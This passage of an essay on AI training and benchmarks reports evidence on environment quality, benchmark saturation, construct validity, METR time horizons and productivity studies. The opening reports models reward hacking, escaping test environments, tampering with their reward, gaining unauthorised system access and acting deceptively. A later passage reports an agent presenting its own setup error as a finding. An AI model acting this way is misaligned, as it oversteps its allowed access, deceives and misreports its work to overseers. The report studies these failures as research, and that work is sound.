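The evidence that faulty environments worsen a model's behavior is more direct. Anthropic deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. The model pursued high scores even when this meant causing harm. In simulations, it broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several publicly available Claude models behaved as badly. The experiment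 shows that reward hacking can teach a model to behave this way, but it doesn't measure how much of this behavior a normal model has learned, because training only on exploitable environments is far more extreme than training on an ordinary mix with some faults.

This makes it harder to say how much faulty environments contributed to the incidents of 2026, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan said there was evidence that the environments were one contributor. In August Anthropic had called this a hypothesis. A month later it reported that it had found no single root cause for one of the main problems, the models' tendency to explain away signs that the systems were real. This tendency did not increase during RL runs, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding it. Adding environments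 designed to teach better conduct reduced the tendency, so RL can also help correct it.

During a July 2026 evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how they were scored. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes reward hacking in its analysis of the incident.

A company can develop a more capable model and still be unable to sell it because the model behaves badly. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. These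 reports don't trace the behaviour to faulty environments.

The delay was short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. But that month the company wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. If models keep learning bad behavior in training, the quality of environments could limit how quickly customers get stronger models, even while companies' internal models continue to improve.

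## When benchmarks stop telling strong models apart

Faulty graders distort testing as well as training, and this matters most when the models being compared are nearly equal. Premise 6 of the bottleneck argument is that benchmarks no longer separate the strongest models. Checking this for a particular benchmark requires comparing the gap between two models' scores with the errors in measuring that gap.

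### Sampling error and answer-key error

Suppose that model A solves 93% of 500 programming tasks and model B solves 94%. B solved five more tasks, but a different 500 tasks of the same kind might have put A ahead. The standard error estimates how much a score typically varies from one such set of tasks to another. For a score *s* on *n* tasks, it is

SE = √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*)

The standard error is 1.14 points for A and 1.06 for B. The standard error of the gap between them is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 1.56 points. By the usual 95% standard, a gap has to be 1.96 times its standard error, here 3.1 points, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The actual gap is one point, and establishing a difference that small between scores this high would take about 4,700 tasks.

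Sampling error is separate from the noise Lambert measured by rerunning the same tasks. It is often smaller when both models attempt the same tasks, because only tasks that one solves and the other fails affect the comparison. If B solved 15 tasks that A failed, and A solved 10 that B failed, the standard error of the gap would be 1.0 point, still as large as the gap.

Mistakes in the answer key add to this. If the tests wrongly rejected six of A's solutions and none of B's, A was really the better model. A benchmark is statistically saturated when the gaps between the leading models are smaller than these errors combined.

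### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks for saturation. They call a benchmark saturated when its leading models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score it seems to allow. If the leaders are indistinguishable but well below that ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a better kind of model may spread the scores out again. Because ceilings are hard to estimate, their index mainly measures how close the leaders' scores are to each other. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get *R*, then calculate e^(−*R*²), which is near 1 when the leaders are tied and near 0 when their scores clearly differ.

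On this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks scored at least 0.7, which the researchers count as high saturation. That number depends on their unusual choice to compute the standard error from the square root of the number of tasks, which they made to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating. Under this rule, 500 tasks count as about 22. If the best and fifth-best scores on a 500-task benchmark were 94% and 93%, the index would be 0.98 by this rule but 0.66 with all 500 tasks. When the researchers tried the full number of tasks, the benchmarks kept roughly the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The study is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are highly saturated.

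Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This trend is not statistically significant by itself, but when the researchers considered many properties together, age and having few tasks were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The number of tasks matters partly because the saturation formula uses the standard error, which is smaller when there are more tasks. Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping the test data private made no detectable difference, but this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

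### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and keeping 500. In each problem, a model receives a bug report or feature request and the code as it stood at the time. Its change to the code must pass all of the problem's tests, which are hidden from the model.

At first the benchmark separated models well. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) sorts the agents on the benchmark's leaderboard into tiers, starting a new tier only when an agent is significantly worse than the best one in the tier above. In September 2024 the top ten agents spanned 19.2 points and three tiers. Two years later they spanned 3.6 points and formed a single tier, and none of the 45 pairs differed significantly. Even together, the ten had solved only 91% of the problems, so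 the benchmark had not run out of tasks.

One reason benchmarks stop separating strong models is that the leading agents succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that, of 500 tasks, the agents all solve 285 and all fail 51, which leaves 164 to tell them apart. It also found that changing the harness could move one model's score by as much as 29.8 points. The leaderboard therefore ranks combinations of model and harness, so two entries can tie even if the benchmark could separate their models under equal conditions.

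Weak tests are another problem. Dong and colleagues applied stricter tests from an earlier project, which rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions. The share ranged from 10.8% to 23.2% across agents, so the original tests had favoured some over others. Correcting the scores cut the top tier among the leading 30 agents from 23 agents to five, which means better tests did recover real differences. But they didn't settle the order of close neighbours. The correction reversed eight of 18 neighbouring pairs, about as many as deleting the same share of passes at random.

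OpenAI found the opposite error, in which tests fail correct work. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which led OpenAI to ask whether the models or the tasks were to blame. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. They judged 59.4% of these tasks so flawed that even the most capable model or person would find them extremely difficult or impossible. In one, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentions that name. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that failed them and solved everything else would score about 84%.

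A model can still pass such a task if it has memorized the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its chain of thought for one of them, it recalled when the software had introduced the parameter that the hidden tests required. OpenAI also prompted GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with hints or task numbers, and they reproduced original fixes or task descriptions, sometimes word for word. A higher score could therefore reflect more exposure to the benchmark in training.

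OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. Dong and colleagues examined 57 model cards, the documents companies publish about new models, for flagship models from seven laboratories. The last card to include the benchmark dates from April. The researchers point out that laboratories drop benchmarks for many reasons, so the other six may not have dropped this one for the same reasons as OpenAI.

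OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which frontier models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents and researchers found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. The company estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some broken tasks, perhaps because their tests accept incomplete fixes.

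### Pass/fail grading and graded credit

Dong and colleagues argue that much of this saturation comes from pass/fail grading, which treats a bare pass and an outstanding solution alike. They tested this by re-scoring published runs from eight benchmarks. The clearest case is ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which solutions earn a numerical score. The official scores separate the top ten of 145 models into three tiers. When the researchers recorded only whether each run matched the median human contestant, five models passed on 39 of the 40 problems. The top ten then fell into one tier, even though nearly half of all runs had beaten the median contestant. Adding credit for results above the human level restored all three tiers, while adding partial credit below it made no difference.

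The usual remedy is to set a higher bar. Requiring models to match each contest's winner separated the best recent models into two tiers, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every problem, so their scores could not distinguish them from one another.

Dong and colleagues propose a graded score instead. Let *J* be the quantity the task measures, such as speed, *J*base a starting level and *J*ref the level an expert reached:

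score = log(*J* / *J*base) / log(*J*ref / *J*base)

The score can't go below 0 or above 3, and an invalid solution gets 0. Suppose the task is to speed up a database query, and an expert made it four times as fast:

| Speed-up | Pass/fail at the expert's level | Graded score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 2-fold | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4-fold | 1 | 1 |
| 16-fold | 1 | 2 |
| 64-fold or more | 1 | 3 |

The logarithm gives every doubling the same credit, up to the limit. Without it, a few tasks with huge values would dominate the average. On ALE-Bench, 5% of the tasks would account for 79% of the total score, compared with 11% with the logarithm.

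The researchers also reran 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of work in a computer terminal, after changing the tests to print the quantity they measure. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro had tied on pass/fail. On a task about speeding up a portfolio calculation, all three passed every time, but Claude's median solution was 10.9 times as fast as the original, while the others' were 1.3 times as fast. But across all 13 tasks, with three attempts at each, graded scoring separated only one of the three tied pairs, and did so narrowly.

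Graded scores don't always separate models better than pass/fail results. On MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions, pass/fail results separated models into four tiers and graded scores into three. On SWE-fficiency, where models speed up real software, the official score is continuous, but it averages results in a way that lets failed tasks dominate. It put all seven models in one tier, while a pass/fail score separated them into four.

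The larger limitation is that many tasks don't measure a quantity that could earn graded credit. Only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 do, and Dong and colleagues found no such tasks in a sample of 30 from SWE-bench Verified. A bug fix usually works or it doesn't, so graded credit would probably not have helped SWE-bench Verified distinguish strong models.

### METR's time horizons

METR gets around the 100% limit by measuring difficulty in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, as measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model completes half the time. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve of this form:

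chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *H* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *H* is the model's horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and an invented β of 0.6, the model would succeed on 77% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. These are averages, and a model's success rate can vary a lot between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks near that length and always failed on another third.

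The horizon has no maximum, but METR can measure it only if the suite contains enough tasks that the model fails. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, of which 31 took people eight hours or more. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five took 16 hours or more. By February, METR was calling this suite nearly saturated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers almost 15 months of progress. Understanding AI pointed out in April that this uncertainty made it impossible to tell whether progress had really sped up.

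The estimates also became more sensitive to details of the analysis. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. In May, it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR could no longer use the suite to set an upper bound on the strongest models' horizons. It reported only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, and Metavert reports that METR could not give a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol.

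METR's update of 20 November raised the limit by adding tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra now completes tasks of about a working week, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months. However, METR now has to rely more on estimated human times, and Kinniment and colleagues themselves describe the relevant capabilities as getting harder to measure. Models may also soon outgrow the new range. At the current pace, a horizon of 40 hours becomes 160 hours, or about a month of work, in just over seven months. Timing three professionals on a single task of that length would take three months of paid work.

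Two re-analyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But if the human times were systematically wrong by about as much as people differ from each other, the horizons could change by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

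### What can guide development instead

Premise 6 holds for some benchmarks but not others. The top ten agents form one tier on both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, but ALE-Bench still separates its leaders.

A saturated benchmark can still show a developer that a new version has fallen from 94% to 85%. It is poor at showing which of two small improvements is better, but a developer choosing between them doesn't need 95% confidence. If two versions have true scores of 93% and 94%, and the developer keeps whichever does better on 500 tasks, the sampling error above implies that it will keep the better one about 74% of the time. Bad answer keys and memorised answers do more damage, because they can favour the worse version however many tasks there are.

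Harder tasks can separate the models again, but they are expensive to write and check, and models can catch up quickly, as they did on SWE-Bench Pro. Hard benchmarks also tend to be small. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a new test of work on professional spreadsheets, has 70 tasks. For a model that passes half of them, the standard error can be as large as 6 points, so two such models might have to differ by about 17 points before anyone could be confident which was better. Replacing benchmarks frequently also makes progress harder to follow. In the model cards that Dong and colleagues studied, only a third of the results for agents could be compared with those of the same company's previous flagship model. Rerunning a few old models on each new benchmark would help to link results across benchmarks.

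Graded scoring takes less work. In the Terminal-Bench rerun, exposing the measured quantity took one or two lines of code per task. But graded scoring requires a quantity that matters and that the model can't easily fake, and it still needs a rule for what counts as valid. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer-science research, reports both a pass rate and the margin over a human reference. The two sometimes conflict because a pass requires every metric to hold at once. Other new tests are still all-or-nothing. *sudo L7* (2026) gives coding agents 60 tasks meant for senior engineers and fails any attempt that only partly meets even one essential criterion.

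Capability indices such as Epoch AI's reuse existing scores, so they add little cost. But an index can't separate two models if every benchmark they were tested on is saturated, so it needs a steady supply of new benchmarks. It also reflects whatever its benchmarks cover. Epoch AI notes that the measures on which it found faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two models at the top of the index still fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees.

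Measuring pretraining loss requires no answer key and takes little compute once a company has set aside suitable text. But it doesn't capture the effects of post-training, so a developer comparing two RL runs on the same base model would get the same loss for both and still need a benchmark to choose between them.

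## Whether benchmark scores predict useful work

A benchmark has construct validity if it measures the ability its designers say it measures. A benchmark can tell models apart without having construct validity, just as a typing test could rank a hundred novelists without ties but would not help a publisher decide whose books to buy. Premise 7 of the bottleneck argument is that AI benchmarks lack construct validity, so their scores do not track useful work.

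Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent an ability. GSM8K, for example, is meant to represent multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer school word problems, and the metric is whether each answer exactly matches the key. A high score is evidence of reasoning only if the problems require it and the model has no other way to get the answers.

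Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested ideas such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid. Some faults are easy to miss, such as AIME's use of numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy for contestants, who can't use calculators. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't predict how well the model will handle larger numbers.

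The review leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, and its coverage ends before most tests of AI agents appeared. A test may also be good even if the paper describing it offers no evidence of validity. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics and object mainly when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning.

### Three ways a score can mislead

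Contamination means that test questions, or close variants of them, were in the model's training data. Models did significantly worse on new questions written to resemble those in GSM8K, which suggests that they had seen some of the originals.

Narrow training can make a benchmark score misleading even if the model has never seen a test question. A model trained on thousands of tasks in the style of a test may be good at that style and little else, and Sutskever suspects this has happened. It can happen without anyone intending it. Bean and colleagues point out that researchers keep whichever methods raise the score on a popular benchmark, so the methods gradually become fitted to it.

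The third cause is that test questions usually come with all the context needed to answer them. An employee has to find out what the client really wants, which of four spreadsheets is current, and what a colleague tried last year.

| Cause | Where performance drops |
|---|---|
| Contamination | On new questions of the same kind |
| Narrow training | On the same skill in an unfamiliar form |
| Missing context | When the model has to find the information itself |

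The usual remedy, writing new questions, deals only with contamination. To detect the other two problems, testers have to change the kind of task or test the model in a real workplace.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

For *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks that people at Epoch AI had done, and the agents failed all three. Epoch AI then built a larger collection of tasks from its regular work, in five categories that include graphic design and planning research projects. It grades the results by hand against a rubric of what it expects from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to AI.

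*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), published in October, reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65%. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index were also close, at 164 and 166. In November, Hong tested six models, including the successors of both, and none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as its predecessor, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although their index scores were again nearly equal.

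A model that scores 65% can save less than 65% of the labour. Hong and colleagues note that the models may be meeting the easier items on the rubric, and that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces if a person had submitted it. If a task takes an employee eight hours, a model's draft that takes two hours to check and three to repair saves three hours. If the employee spends two hours checking the draft and then has to start again, the employee loses those two hours.

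In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's house style and still produced a cluttered chart. In November, models working on research tasks reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference makes a model a poor judge of its own drafts, and would probably make it a poor grader in RL.

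The models were better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch AI would expect a contractor to.

No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch AI chose the tasks. Before the October round, Epoch removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always make models look unready. This doesn't explain the 17-point gap between the two leading models, since both faced the same tasks. But all the tasks come from one small research organisation with its own tastes, and another employer might have ranked the two models differently.

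### How far different tests agree

If benchmarks measure real ability, models that do well on one should also do well on others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* puts this in terms of two requirements from psychology. Tests of the same ability should correlate, which is convergent validity, and they should correlate less with tests of other abilities, which is discriminant validity. The 2026 paper starts from the latent factor model, which in its simplest form is

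score on test *j* = λ*ⱼ* × ability + error

where λ*ⱼ* is how strongly test *j* depends on the ability. If scores and ability are on a standard scale and the errors are independent, the correlation between two tests is the product of their λs. Tests with λs of 0.9 and 0.8 would have a correlation of 0.72.

Scores on different AI benchmarks tend to rise together, so the index can summarize a model in one number and still predict most of its results. Scores on the legal and conceptual tests that Todd cites have risen too. But tests that correlate strongly across all models may correlate only weakly among the few best. Suppose ability varies among all models with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each of two tests adds its own independent error with a standard deviation of 3. The correlation between the tests is 10² / (10² + 3²), or 0.92. If ability among the leading models has a standard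 deviation of only 2 points, the correlation between the same tests for those models is 2² / (2² + 3²), or 0.31.

Correlated benchmarks might also share a weakness. If all of them supply clear instructions and complete information, their common factor will include skill at that kind of task. Only comparing scores with performance on real work can show how much this matters.

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators judge whether the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark launched. The table shows later results from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* beside Epoch AI's index scores and their 90% intervals.

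| Model | Capabilities index | Freelance projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 (156.4–161.5) | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 (155.6–159.8) | 8.3% |

The model with the highest index score also did the most work. The other two rank in the opposite order on work done, but their index scores are too close to rank them reliably. Some of the rise since launch comes from better agent software around the models, so these numbers may overstate how much the models themselves improved.

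Tests of realistic work can also rank the same models differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks, ahead of Fable 5.2, whereas Epoch AI ranked Fable 5.2 above GPT-6.2 Astra. GDPx covers fields in which its designers expect the strongest models to matter most, such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading. Despite ranking first overall, GPT-6.2 Astra did badly at software engineering on GDPx. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found a similar split in the previous pair of models. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points on the overall index but trailed it by three when Lee used only software benchmarks.

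Users' reports suggest another reason for the disagreement. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a post on the thezvi blog, describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. It also seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. Such a model should do better on well-specified problems than on Epoch AI's open-ended tasks with human graders. These are impressions from people who chose to comment, but they fit the results.

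Benchmark scores predict fairly well which of two models will be more useful for work if the models were released a year or two apart, but poorly if both are leading models released in the same month. Premise 7 is too strong if it means that scores and usefulness are unrelated.

### More code than finished software

Software companies have used AI heavily enough to show what happens after a model completes a task. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues review before merging it into the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

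Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the share that reversed an earlier change did not rise. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes both more than doubled, which suggests that developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet a target.

AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with the output, over the same months, of coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Output rose by about 12% on adoption and kept growing with use, to about 1.5 times the original level. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, in early 2026, and could have come from better models, automated review or something unrelated to AI.

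The study also provides a direct but weak test of whether developers get more work done with higher-scoring models. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 during the study, and they score 147, 150 and 155 on Epoch AI's index. AI users' lead over non-users did not grow by a statistically significant amount after any of these releases. But only 36 developers were working without AI by the last release, and the records don't show who used which model, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

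Review was harder to speed up. Each reviewer had to handle twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to about 84%. The steady reversal rate suggests that sudden failures didn't become more common, but it wouldn't reveal code that works today and will be hard to maintain in two years.

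*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks output further along the path from writing code to delivering it to customers. It uses records of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, and matches each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended.

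| Measure of output | Multiple of output without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits therefore rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by human bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code, decide what belongs in the product and launch it. In their model, each stage combines what AI has produced, *A*, with human effort, *H*, and they estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. For a single stage with equal weights, which are invented here for simplicity, the formula is

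output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

When *A* and *H* are both 1, output is 1. Raising *A* to 2.8 increases output to 1.24, and raising *A* without limit increases it only to 1.26. But if *A* stays at 2.8 and people become 30% more productive, output reaches 1.59. At this stage, a model that wrote far better code would add almost nothing to output unless its code also needed less human attention.

Factors other than the model could widen the gap. A team that releases software every second Friday will make the same number of releases however much each one contains, so counting releases may understate progress. When code is easy to produce, people may also start more projects that they never finish. Customers have limited time, too. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in total use of new apps in the first three months after release. They can't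 tell whether the additional apps are worse or whether people haven't found them yet. Their data also omit most software that companies write for their own use.

This evidence is compatible with valid benchmarks. A coding test could measure coding perfectly while a company's output rose by only 30%, because coding was only part of the work. Human review could therefore help explain the small economic effect that Yao blamed on the tests.

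### From misleading scores to slower progress

Misleading benchmark scores can cause a buyer to choose the wrong model or a forecaster to misjudge when AI will reach a given capability, but they slow progress in capabilities only if developers use them to decide what to build.

Suppose a developer tries ten changes to a training method and keeps the one with the highest benchmark score. If scores and real usefulness are normally distributed across the changes, with a correlation of *r*, then

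expected gain in usefulness = *r* × expected gain from choosing by usefulness itself

The best of ten changes is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations better than a typical one. If the correlation between test scores and usefulness (*r*) is 0.6, picking the change with the highest score gains only 0.92 on average. The developer would have to try about 120 changes to gain the full 1.54. Progress can therefore continue with a poor test, but it can require trying many more changes. Training directly on tasks that resemble the test is riskier, because the correlation may fall as the model adapts to the test.

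Vinitsky (2026), in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, argues that a similar problem has held back RL research as a whole. Researchers still rely on variants of PPO, an RL algorithm from about ten years ago that GRPO simplifies. Vinitsky thinks that better algorithms exist but that the field has no agreed way to rank algorithms from benchmark results. Researchers don't use Atari games because they care about the games themselves, so a paper that reports better Atari scores implies that its method will also work on some other problem, which Vinitsky calls the "hidden challenge problem". Papers rarely name that problem, so readers can't check the claim. They take the idea, ignore the results and keep using PPO, which has already worked in games, robotics and language models.

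Computer vision had an advantage here because ImageNet, its standard collection of photographs, was interesting in itself and similar to other problems people wanted to solve. In RL, a new method usually spreads only after it has contributed to a famous success. GRPO spread this way, but Vinitsky notes that methods adopted like this might do worse than their predecessors on the next problem.

Chance also makes algorithms hard to compare, because the same algorithm can give quite different results when run again. *RLiable* (Agarwal and Castro, 2022) describes work on making such comparisons more reliable. Vinitsky cites a finding that even 50 runs may not be enough. With 50 runs per algorithm, the standard error of the gap between two algorithms is √(2/50), or 0.2 times the standard deviation between runs. The gap has to be about 0.39 standard deviations before chance becomes an unlikely explanation,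 and many improvements are smaller. Vinitsky proposes testing algorithms on a very large number of benchmarks and keeping only changes that win under a fixed ranking rule. PufferLib, a project that makes RL environments run much faster, would make this testing faster, but its environments are still stand-ins for the problems people care about.

Some of this applies to language models. Experiments by Cheng et al. and Khatri et al. showed that the effect of a training method can depend on the model and the amount of compute, so a company has good reason to doubt that a result from one small model will hold for its own model.

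But a company that sells a coding agent knows which problem it wants to solve, so its position is closer to computer vision's. It can test a finished model on its own engineers' work and see which version customers prefer. It can also pay for large comparisons like the ones Khatri and colleagues ran. It can adopt a better method without waiting for the field to agree on a ranking.

Vinitsky also doesn't measure how much better the neglected algorithms are. PPO may have lasted because most alternatives add little. The ScaleRL experiments partly fit that view, since no single choice in the recipe had much effect on its performance ceiling. But the whole recipe clearly beat GRPO, so the field could lose a lot by failing to recognise good combinations of choices.

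AI models have improved quickly even though the tests are imperfect. Since the first reasoning models appeared, the top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Models also complete more freelance projects than before. Better tests might have made progress even faster, but nobody has run that comparison.

GPT-6.2 Astra is the best recent example of a model that was less useful than its benchmark scores suggested, since its employee-standard average stayed at 65%. OpenAI seems to have been aware of the problem. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote when the model was released that OpenAI had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with" and would prioritise this in later releases.

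## The methods proposed instead

If the bottleneck argument is right, further progress needs new methods. Researchers have proposed several, most of which keep RL but change what the model learns from. The table groups them by the premise of the argument each one addresses.

| Proposal | Premise it answers | Relation to RL |
|---|---|---|
| Grade steps or tokens instead of whole attempts | 2 (cost), partly 3 (the base model's limits) | Extends RL, and can replace it when a stronger teacher exists |
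| Let models set their own problems | 3, and the shortage of good tasks behind 5 | Extends RL |
| Learn from measured results in the world | 4 (automatic checks) | Extends RL |
| Keep learning after deployment | 7 (scores and useful work) | Can use RL, or no training at all |
| Improve pretraining | 1 (reliance on RL) | Works alongside RL |
| Have AI search for better methods | The conclusion itself | Could change or replace RL |

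Rubric rewards, another answer to premise 4, also extend RL.

### Grading every token

A grader that marked each step would address Karpathy's complaint that training reinforces the wrong turns in a successful attempt. If a solution has 20 steps, each as likely to be right as wrong, marking them separately gives up to 20 bits of information, while a pass-or-fail result gives at most one. But good step-by-step graders are hard to build. DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 lists step-by-step grading among the company's unsuccessful attempts, partly because steps were hard to define and the model could exploit the grader.

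On-policy distillation uses a stronger model as the grader. In ordinary distillation, a student model copies its teacher's answers. Here the student writes its own attempts, so it gets feedback on the mistakes it really makes. Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the company Thinking Machines, presents this as combining the advantages of RL and imitation. The teacher reads the student's attempt and works out how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The training signal for the token is

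signal = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

Suppose a student has to calculate 12 × 15 − 30 and writes that 12 × 15 is 170. With invented probabilities, the signals might be:

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "First", at the start | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.41 |
| "170", for 12 × 15 | 0.50 | 0.01 | −3.91 |
| "140", for 170 − 30 | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |

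The student's final answer is wrong, but the teacher scores each token given the text before it, so only the faulty multiplication gets a large negative signal. Under GRPO, with two correct attempts in a group of eight, all three tokens would have received −0.58. Averaged over the tokens the student could generate, the signal is the negative of the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's and is zero when they match.

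An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore yields 10,000 numbers instead of one, though most are probably close to zero because the two models agree about most tokens. In *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*, Bouyarmane (2026) trained students on only one or two tokens per attempt, about 0.05% of the total. In most cases, this matched or beat training on all of them. The result held for nine teacher-student pairs on mathematics, and also in tests on programming and with ordinary RLVR. So the number of graded tokens is a poor guide to how much a model learns. Learning seems to depend on having a useful signal at the few points where an attempt can go wrong.

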